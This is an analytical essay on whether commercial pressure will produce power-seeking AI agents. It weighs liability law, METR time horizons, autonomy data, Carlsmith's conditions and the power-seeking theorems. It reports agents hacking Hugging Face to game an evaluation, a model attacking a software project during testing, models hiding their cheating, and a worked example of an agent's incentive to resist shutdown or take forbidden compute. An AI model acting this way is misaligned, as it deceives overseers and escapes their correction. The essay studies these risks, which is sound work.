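An agent might save its owner $2,000 a month by running jobs on other people's computers without permission, with a 1 percent chance each month of causing a $1 million failure. The expected damage is $10,000 a month. An owner who expects to pay for only a tenth of that will lose $1,000 a month on average and gain $2,000, so the disobedient agent is the better purchase. The obedient agent is the better purchase only if the owner expects to pay for more than 20 percent of the damage.

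The inference that the market will select for obedient agents is strong when the buyer notices the fault and suffers the harm. Few customers will want an agent that empties their bank accounts to buy computing power. The inference is weaker when the harm falls on others, when buyers underestimate how often it happens, or when the agent's shortcut is worth a lot.

### Damage to other people

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the first of these problems at length. Garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mining companies and airlines all competed at the expense of safety for a time, because others bore much of the cost. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear it.

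Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show that safety can be a commercial advantage. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. But these are only a few companies, and Cruise was penalized by regulators as well as customers. A car crash is also easy to see and usually to trace to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and where market forces arguably failed to make companies protect the public.

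Office agents could resemble either case. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) discusses an agent's breach of security at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Medicare had a grievance whether or not the agent's user was satisfied. The article argues that the user or the AI company should pay for such damage, and that both should be liable for the full amount if fault can't be determined. A California law moves in this direction. According to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, it bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

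Laws like these raise *s* in the formula, so they strengthen the optimists' case. They work less well for losses too large for the company to pay. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement*, an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor write that markets are "notoriously bad" at pricing rare disasters and harm to third parties. Their example is cyberattacks. The insurance market Lloyd's has warned that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it doesn't cover severe state-backed attacks.

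Customer choice also won't restrain people who want a harmful agent, and Byrnes expected some people to build one even if control were easy. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to this danger by strengthening whatever such an agent might attack.

### Faults that customers miss

A buyer can reject an agent only for faults it knows about. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 jobs, a company that tries it on 200 jobs has about a 2 percent chance of seeing the fault. It would need about 30,000 trial jobs for a 95 percent chance. If customers then give the agent a million jobs a year, the fault will occur about 100 times a year.

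In the Mechanize founders' account, some of those hundred cases will come to light and the developer will fix the fault. That is plausible if each case is small and someone recognizes the fault, but faults are harder to recognize when agents work in large teams. Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, points out in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems* that an agent may divide a task among thousands of others, and nobody can then easily reconstruct who decided what.

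Better measurement would help buyers. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. A single success rate would rank an agent that completes 96 percent of its jobs but occasionally deletes a database above one that completes 95 percent and does nothing alarming in the rest, even though the second is the better purchase.

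Deliberate concealment is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and think defenders have the advantage, because they can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three writers of the AI 2027 scenario agreed that AIs will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations miss, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

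This answer depends on firms limiting what any agent can do, even one with a perfect record, rather than on customers spotting a dishonest agent. But a firm whose agent has worked well for two years has a strong commercial reason to loosen those limits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment, and the three AI 2027 authors expect other forms of control to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

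### Shortcuts that raise the score

Developers train and test many possible versions of an agent and choose among them before any customer does. At this stage, a version can gain an advantage by taking a forbidden shortcut. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. No customer had asked for this or could have refused to pay for it. The Anthropic model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 was also in a test at the UK AI Security Institute.

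The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, believes that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. If so, when a new version has fewer known faults, the developer may have fixed them or the model may have learned to hide them. This complicates the founders' evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because people could easily see whether those models followed instructions.

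If the founders are right about training, developers who reward shortcuts will get agents that take them, as in the example of the spare servers. Their behavior will then depend heavily on the simulated workplaces and tests that companies like Mechanize build. Barnett and colleagues count cheating for reward and flattery among the most plausible future risks, because current systems already do both. They consider these problems very different from a plot to kill everyone, and expect developers to keep working on them.

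Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that training an agent to maximize a single measure over a long period is a notorious source of misbehavior, but think that agents built this way will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. This was easier to believe in April 2025. In May 2026, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they criticized Google's announcement that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916, but still counted the project among mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Only six months earlier, the joint statement with the AI 2027 team had predicted that AI would be incapable of this until it could do virtually everything a person can.

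Crooked Timber doubts that a firm can restrain such an agent and keep it useful because, like MIRI, it expects a persistent agent to treat restraints as obstacles. It proposes giving up many of the abilities that make agents attractive, such as logging in with passwords and making payments. If that is right, obedient agents will be less useful than the optimists suppose, and fewer buyers will choose them unless the law penalizes buyers for choosing the alternative.

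### From a forecast to a condition

Narayanan and Kapoor changed part of their view after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. Known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not used them adequately. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they call for spending on better methods of control and for standards that get companies to use them.

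They think their belief in gradual change has held up, since the rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The Mechanize founders could defend the Microsoft comparison the same way. The incidents show that some dangerous habits appear early enough to study, but not that all of them do, because an agent that hid its actions well would not be among the known cases.

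Narayanan and Kapoor concede less of the first premise than Mechanize's founders do. They accept that firms will automate a great deal and that some agents already work for long periods, but they expect people to keep deciding what the agents should do and to remain responsible for the results. Neither group clearly rejects the second premise. Mechanize's founders expect some AIs to be able to resist control, and rely on training to give them decent motives. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limits that would make sense even if every agent had a reason to seek power.

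Both groups reject the third premise, that agents will seek power in ways people can't correct. The founders still expect people to correct agents as they have corrected other technologies, although Patel reports that Erdil now agrees society needs a serious plan for what is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough in it. They agreed in the joint statement that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful if AI able to do virtually everything people can were in use within the next decade.

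## How strong the pressure is and whether it could be refused

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI agents, while Mechanize's founders think competition makes full automation unavoidable. Both forecasts depend on how much independence firms want in the agents they buy. A firm that gets most of the benefit from an agent that works for an hour and then reports back has little reason to pay for one that works alone for a month.

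### What a 27-hour horizon means

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

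Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them tenfold in a year.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A firm also can't assume that one of two attempts at a 27-hour task will succeed. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying helped only with the rest.

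METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can usually score the result, and the people who set the human times knew no more about the project than a new employee would. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. In its previous task set, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

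Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models have now passed that easier range, which makes their fast recent progress more impressive.

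Results from actual workplaces are lower. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks without help in October 2026. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that at a stricter standard of 80 percent success, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times too high for this work.

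Judgment remains a weak point for AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models came close to METR's standard, which models had clearly missed a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none did the work as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

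### How much autonomy people grant

A firm may also give an agent less freedom than the agent could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents, such as running code or sending a message. It also examined sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where researchers could follow the work from start to finish.

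Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. In early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand runs lasted more than about 45 minutes, nearly double the length of three months earlier. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that users were giving them more as they came to trust the product. The longest runs then became slightly shorter, perhaps because many new users had joined.

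By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned off this requirement in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of runs compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is roughly the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The data can't show how often users should have stepped in but didn't.

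Across customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of actions, and only 0.8 percent of actions looked irreversible. But people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Gwern's bottleneck calculation would lead one to expect this, since approving each step takes the most time when there are many steps. The figures are limited because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test a change and undo it.

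People have handed more work to agents since then. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's own researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. More than a tenth were running at least sixteen, which is too many for anyone to follow every step. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices customers pay.

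OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. The respondents work for a company that sells agents, and the question was hypothetical, but even half of those amounts would be a large sacrifice.

However, the question only compared having agents with having none. The difference between what researchers would pay for an agent that works alone for a week and for one that checks in every hour may be much smaller. METR's investigation of Anthropic gives some reason to think so. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 percent of the speedup to the use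 of AI. Yet Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants. If that is right, one of the most automated companies in the world gets large gains while people still direct the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Compounding errors and the cost of checking

Firms also have an economic reason to avoid long unsupervised runs. If an agent completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. For 500 steps, the chance is below 1 percent. Small improvements in reliability therefore matter a great deal for long tasks. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90 percent.

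Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents behave roughly like this, with a constant risk of failure for each hour of a task. Gus Hamilton later argued that the risk may fall as the task goes on. One formula covers both ideas. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*P* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*κ*).

When *κ* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. When *κ* is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton estimated *κ* at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people.

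In OpenAI's figures, agents finish 46 percent of tasks lasting around three hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, they would finish roughly 21 percent of tasks lasting around six. TechRadar reports a success rate of 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. Errors therefore seem to accumulate more slowly than the constant-risk model predicts, although researchers may have chosen long tasks they thought suited the agents.

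A firm must also pay someone to check the results. Suppose a task would take an employee 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. Each attempt by an agent costs $700 to run and takes a reviewer eight hours, which adds $1,200. With a five-hour horizon and a *κ* of 0.7, the agent succeeds on about 5 percent of attempts. The firm would need about 20 attempts and spend around $37,000, so the employee is cheaper. Even if computing were free, the reviewer would cost more than $23,000. On these numbers firms will prefer short, limited jobs, particularly ones that a program can check, such as code with a good set of tests.

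A five-hour horizon was about the best available at the start of 2026. With METR's newer figure of 27 hours, the same agent would succeed on about 40 percent of attempts, and the firm would spend around $4,700, less than it would pay the employee. Longer horizons can therefore make the agent cheaper than the employee within a year, even if errors accumulate in the same way. But if the agent's horizon on the firm's real work is three hours, as OpenAI's data suggest, it would succeed on fewer than 2 percent of attempts. The calculation also assumes that a failed task is worth repeating, and GPT-5's record on METR's tasks makes that doubtful.

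The same uncertainty affects forecasts. A forecast in early 2026, based on a five-hour horizon that doubled every seven months, gave agents even odds of completing month-long tasks (160 working hours) by around January 2029. If the horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, they would get there around August 2027. If it was three hours, the same pace would get them there in mid-2028. Naam's data suggest that progress on real work is slower, so the January 2029 forecast could still be right for many jobs but far too late for tasks with checkable answers.

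Cost also depends on the kind of work. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent produces an improvement more cheaply than a person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the metric's first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were the better choice for budgets above that range. The models were older than today's best, and the task was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

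Firms currently have good reason to keep many agents on short jobs with frequent checks. That reason will weaken as agents become more reliable, and firms that pay for checking will look for ways to do less of it.

### What society would give up

A company can stop using agents, but it would lose business to its competitors, and a society that refused them would lose economic growth. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated the loss of growth by comparing two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do their work at least as well as they can, and firms can copy it as often as their computing power allows.

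Sytsma used a standard growth model in which researchers produce ideas that raise productivity, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. In Tool World, the supply of researchers can grow only as fast as the human population allows, while in Agent World anyone with enough computers can add more researchers. Sytsma ran the model many times for 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions.

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median case. By 2045 it was on average about 3.6 times as large. Much of that average comes from a few extreme runs in which Agent World's economy became several orders of magnitude larger. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make an economy only about twice as large after 20 years. In about 2 percent of the runs Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and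 short of computing power.

Sytsma built much of this result into the model, and says Agent World's lead is therefore unsurprising. Sytsma also assumes that developers have made the agents safe and that the transition costs little. The two worlds differ in generality as well as agency, since Tool World has only narrow, specialized AI while Agent World has AI that can do everything a person can. A society might instead permit very general AI that advises people but forbid it to act alone. Sytsma's figures don't cover that option, which would presumably cost less than Tool World.

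The report also estimates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much people dislike risk. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would be as bad as losing 100 years of today's GDP should therefore prefer Tool World if agents add more than about 1 to 3 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Many people who disagree about the risk would put it on different sides of that range, so the economic estimate can't settle the question for them.

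### Keeping the benefits without the agents

Some researchers hope to avoid this trade by designing AI that provides most of the benefits without long-horizon goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions.

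Scientist AI would keep several theories in play and weight each by how well the data support it. For a question *x* and data *D*, the probability of an answer *y* is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*θ* | *D*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *θ*), summed over the theories *θ*.

Suppose a hospital asks a system whether a new drug will cause harm. One theory, with 70 percent of the weight, puts the chance at 1 percent, and another, with the other 30 percent, puts it at 40 percent. The system should answer about 13 percent, the weighted average. If it used only the theory with the most weight, it would answer 1 percent and hide the disagreement.

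Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat what people write as evidence to explain, whereas a language model learns to imitate it. They hope this will prevent the system from picking up human aims, such as a desire to survive. Scientists could use it to develop hypotheses and choose experiments. Companies could use it as a guard that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

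Under the second use, some people would still run agents, and the guard would need very accurate estimates of risk. If a company's agents take 10 million actions a year and the guard lets through any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the company could still expect up to ten disasters a year.

An earlier proposal, the Comprehensive AI Services design that Shah discussed, comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler thought an economy of specialized systems could have general intelligence even if no single system did. A client who wants a new factory could ask one service to propose designs, another to find their flaws and a third to estimate their costs. Each service would get a limited job, a limited budget and a deadline. If some services specialize in building others, the collection can take on new kinds of work quickly.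 People can choose among its proposals at each stage.

One objection to both proposals is that a user can turn such a system into an agent with a short program that calls it in a loop, as is done with language models. If the program keeps querying Scientist AI about how to raise this year's profits, and buying up a competitor's suppliers would raise them most, the honest answer will be to buy them. A manager can get a similar result by chaining Drexler's services together.

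This objection shows that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, but the design still matters. A wrapped system gets its long-term goal from the program, and the part that does the thinking has no reason to defend that goal. An inspector who finds the program can shut it down without working out a neural network's goals. But someone must have the authority and a reason to inspect the system, and the user who wrote the program wants the profits from running it.

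Non-agentic systems also have to compete with agents. If one costs twice as much or takes a month longer to produce the same result, many customers will buy the agent. Anthropic's experience with AI assistants suggests that the gap may be small for some valuable work, but it could widen if agents learn to do long tasks reliably.

### Who can refuse

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess risks and admit outside testers, some of whom would work inside the companies. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

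Anthropic could adopt most of these rules by itself, but it might want its competitors to follow them too because of the waiting period. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that stops for 60 to 90 days while its rivals continue will fall behind them by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. OpenAI's leaders have expressed a similar wish for joint action. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Sam Altman's hope that the field can agree on common limits.

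These proposals are evidence that the leading developers doubt they can resist competition alone, but not conclusive evidence, because large companies sometimes favor rules that burden smaller rivals. The proposals also wouldn't stop anyone from selling agents. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the waiting period would only slow the use of AI to build more AI.

If governments can influence how AI develops, the difference between the two routes to the first premise affects what a law could achieve. A law against goal-directed agents could work only by keeping AI weak if every sufficiently capable system had to become such an agent. But if developers build agents because customers pay for them, a law can change what developers build while allowing AI to become more capable. Such a law could limit training on the results of long tasks, require a person's approval for certain actions, or make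 owners pay for the damage their agents cause.

Such laws would need to bind competitors in other countries, or the companies that obeyed them would lose business to those that didn't. Mechanize's founders doubt this is possible for a technology without a close substitute. But for much of today's work, agents that run in short stretches under supervision are a fairly close substitute for autonomous ones, so restricting long unsupervised runs would cause less economic loss now than it will if time horizons keep doubling.

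## Whether profitable agents meet the conditions for power-seeking

Restricting long unsupervised runs protects people only if the agents firms would otherwise run have some reason to seek power. Working alone for a week doesn't by itself give an agent such a reason. The agent also needs aims that power would serve, enough time to use that power, and no stronger reason to avoid seeking it.

### Carlsmith's conditions

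In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that earlier work on power-seeking, including some of Carlsmith's own, was too vague about instrumental convergence. The essay gives a fuller list of conditions that an agent must meet before it seeks power.

Some of the conditions for power-seeking concern agency. An agent must be able to search for plans and choose among them, and its behavior must come from that planning. It must carry a plan through to the end. Its search must also include plans for gaining power that its principals don't want it to have. Other conditions concern motivation. The agent must care at least a little about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be. Finally, seeking power must be better than the agent's best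 alternative, given everything it cares about.

| Condition | Does commercial demand supply it? |
|---|---|
| Makes plans and acts on them | Yes |
| Carries plans through | Yes |
| Cares about outcomes in the world | Yes, for jobs that firms judge by results |
| Considers ways to gain forbidden power | Partly: buyers want the knowledge and creativity this takes, but not the plans |
| Cares about a long enough period | For some jobs |
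| Has more reason to seek power than not to | No: buyers want the opposite, though they may not get it |

Carlsmith thinks that anyone trying to build a good artificial assistant or employee is already trying to meet the conditions in the first three rows. It is less clear that an agent will consider forbidden plans, since a well-behaved one might never think of them. But a capable planner will usually understand how people gain power, and some jobs require it to think about misconduct, such as testing a bank's security by working out how someone could rob it.

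It is also uncertain whether profitable agents would meet the time condition. Many profitable tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for agents that care about the unlimited future. But helping a company grow for five years or managing a retirement fund would need a fairly long horizon. Developers could also create a longer horizon by accident, for instance if they trained an agent to be harmless and it came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

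The last condition depends on how the agent compares its options. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live under a false identity afterwards. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. An employer can therefore make theft less likely by paying well, hiring honest people or improving security. Developers can likewise shape an agent's motives, its options or both.

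### How many tasks, and how strong a scruple

Suppose an agent completes each task with probability 0.90, and extra computing power would raise this to 0.95. Acquiring that power would mean giving up one completed task. An agent that cares about *N* tasks would complete 0.05*N* more of them on average with the extra power, so it has reason to acquire it only if *N* is more than 20.

If the owner allows the purchase, this is ordinary good management. Now suppose the agent would have to break a rule, and that it minds breaking the rule as much as it would mind losing *w* completed tasks. It will go ahead only if

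0.05*N* > 1 + *w*.

With 100 tasks, the extra power is worth 5, so any *w* above 4 stops the agent.

*N* is measured in tasks, not days. An agent that answers 200 emails a day could have an *N* above 20 in a morning, but only if it cares about the whole batch. If training has taught it to care about each email separately, *N* is 1 however many it answers. A long job can also raise *N*, because it contains many smaller tasks that the same resources would help with. METR's time horizons don't measure *N*, since an agent may be able to finish a long job without caring about anything after it.

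The gains are also limited. Suppose each further purchase costs the same and halves the remaining failures. An agent with 100 tasks would stop after three purchases, because a fourth would add only about 0.6 of a task. Perfect success would bring only 10 more completed tasks than the agent could expect at the start, so a *w* above 10 would rule out any rule-breaking for this purpose. An agent told to earn as much money as possible has no such limit.

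The risk of getting caught matters even more. If the owner shuts the agent down whenever an attempt fails, a failure prevents it from completing the 90 tasks it otherwise would have. Even an agent with no scruples should then try for the extra computing power only if its chance of success is above about 96 percent.

In this example, the agent has a much stronger motive to avoid shutdown than to gain resources. If the owner is about to switch it off with 100 tasks left, it stands to lose the 90 it would otherwise complete, and it has little to lose by resisting. A 10 percent chance of staying on is worth 9 tasks to the agent, so *w* must be about 9 to stop it from trying. But this assumes that the agent wants to complete the tasks itself. If it only wants somebody to complete them, and the owner has an equally good replacement ready, it gains nothing by resisting.

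Much of the disagreement about profitable agents is over the sizes of *N* and *w*. Grace suggests that *N* may be small and *w* large. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money for better chess-playing. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so they may have little use for agents that plan that far ahead. Employers also tend to prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

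MIRI expects *w* to be low in persistent agents, while Mechanize's founders think developers can keep it high through training. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce an agent's chance of success. Belrose and Pope would probably question the calculation itself, since they think trained systems act mostly from habit.

Firms can't give an agent a strong dislike of acquiring things. Carlsmith points out that an AI that runs a company has to win customers and raise money, so it can't be averse to all power-seeking. It has to be averse only to the kinds its owners don't intend, and developers have to teach it the difference.

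### Weak pseudo-agents

The calculation assumes an agent that notices every worthwhile opportunity, but Grace doubts that useful systems need to do this. Strict utility maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so Grace calls all real agents "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a machine that would fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. "Weak pseudo-agents" make some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like maximizers than people do.

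Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably or run someone's social media accounts. But it would not look for strange new ways to tidy a house, and it would not tend to make itself more consistent. In the example with computing power, it would acquire more only if it happened to have a reflex for doing so.

Buyers want an agent so that they can state an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. A weak pseudo-agent lets them do this to some extent, though less well than a maximizer would. But if a maximizer causes disaster whenever its goal is slightly wrong, it should also cause smaller, expensive accidents, which buyers will want to avoid. Grace therefore expects the most profitable agents to be much less goal-directed than maximizers. They may still be more goal-directed than is good for society,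 because some of the accidents will hurt people other than the buyers.

Grace also argues that nobody knows how strongly economic pressure, training and coherence push systems toward goal-directedness, or how goal-directed a system must be to cause a catastrophe.

The reflex example works only in situations the designers foresaw, and firms want agents for week-long jobs largely because nobody can foresee what will come up. Carlsmith expects that effective planners with more than human ability will, by default, search through a wide range of creative plans. Some forms of power are also easy to find. Even a weak pseudo-agent could keep a password after a job ends or start an extra server. Grace's objection is much stronger against the prediction that such an agent would go on to seek control of everything.

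Nobody knows how demanding the conditions for power-seeking are. This makes it hard to be confident that commercial agents will be dangerous, or that they will keep falling short of those conditions as firms give them longer and less predictable work.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Shah and three colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. They studied agents in simplified worlds where each state carries a reward and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They proved that in many such worlds, most ways of assigning the rewards make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

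Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. It cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 99 places to settle, staying on would be best in 99 percent of cases. This is true even if the robot has no fear of being off, because most of the outcomes it might want are available only if it stays on.

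The theorem covers more complicated worlds by comparing the futures that two actions make possible. If one action leads to at least as many futures of the same kinds as the other, roughly at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor it as favor the other. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Turner has since decided that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The paper treats a reward function as if it specified what an agent wants, an idea he now rejects. Training also doesn't produce the best possible policy. A critic had told him early on that the best arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably include vast knowledge at birth, so studying it wouldn't help predict what people actually do. Turner rejected this criticism but later called that a serious error that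 had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems reveal something about systems that plan toward goals they represent internally.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the earlier result beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. They require only that the decision-making process be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting makes it pursue something else. Turner considers this paper a better guide to realistic agents than the earlier one.

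Commercial agents seem to meet that requirement, since a customer can retarget one by typing a new instruction. But customers don't choose their instructions at random from every possible arrangement of rewards. Few customers mainly want the agent to be off, and most jobs need it to keep running until they are done. Most customers then want it to stop, so the theorem applies better during a job than at the end of one.

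In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Victoria Krakovna and Kramar that a trained agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that the proof assumes training has given the agent such a goal, an assumption that Belrose and Pope dispute.

### Thorstad's case against catastrophe

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that no leading defense of instrumental convergence, formal or informal, is strong enough to support a prediction of catastrophe. Such a prediction would require what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which many kinds of agent seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown is a much smaller goal, and Turner and his colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

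Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions. His thought experiment replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 30 states and the robot could otherwise choose among three rooms, the highest reward would be in Dreamland for 30 of every 33 reward functions. By the theorem's logic, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

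A defender of the old argument can accept this and stop counting possible goals, because the agents that firms build have goals that are far from random. A delivery agent's goal is to get parcels delivered, and none arrive while it is in Dreamland. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing roughly what the agent's goal is, so it gives up the claim that the danger would arise under almost any goal.

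A related objection is that the goals an agent might have had don't tell us how it will behave. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers on paper, but upbringing and moral learning made it very unlikely that Thorstad would hold the reverse values. Training could do the same for an AI.

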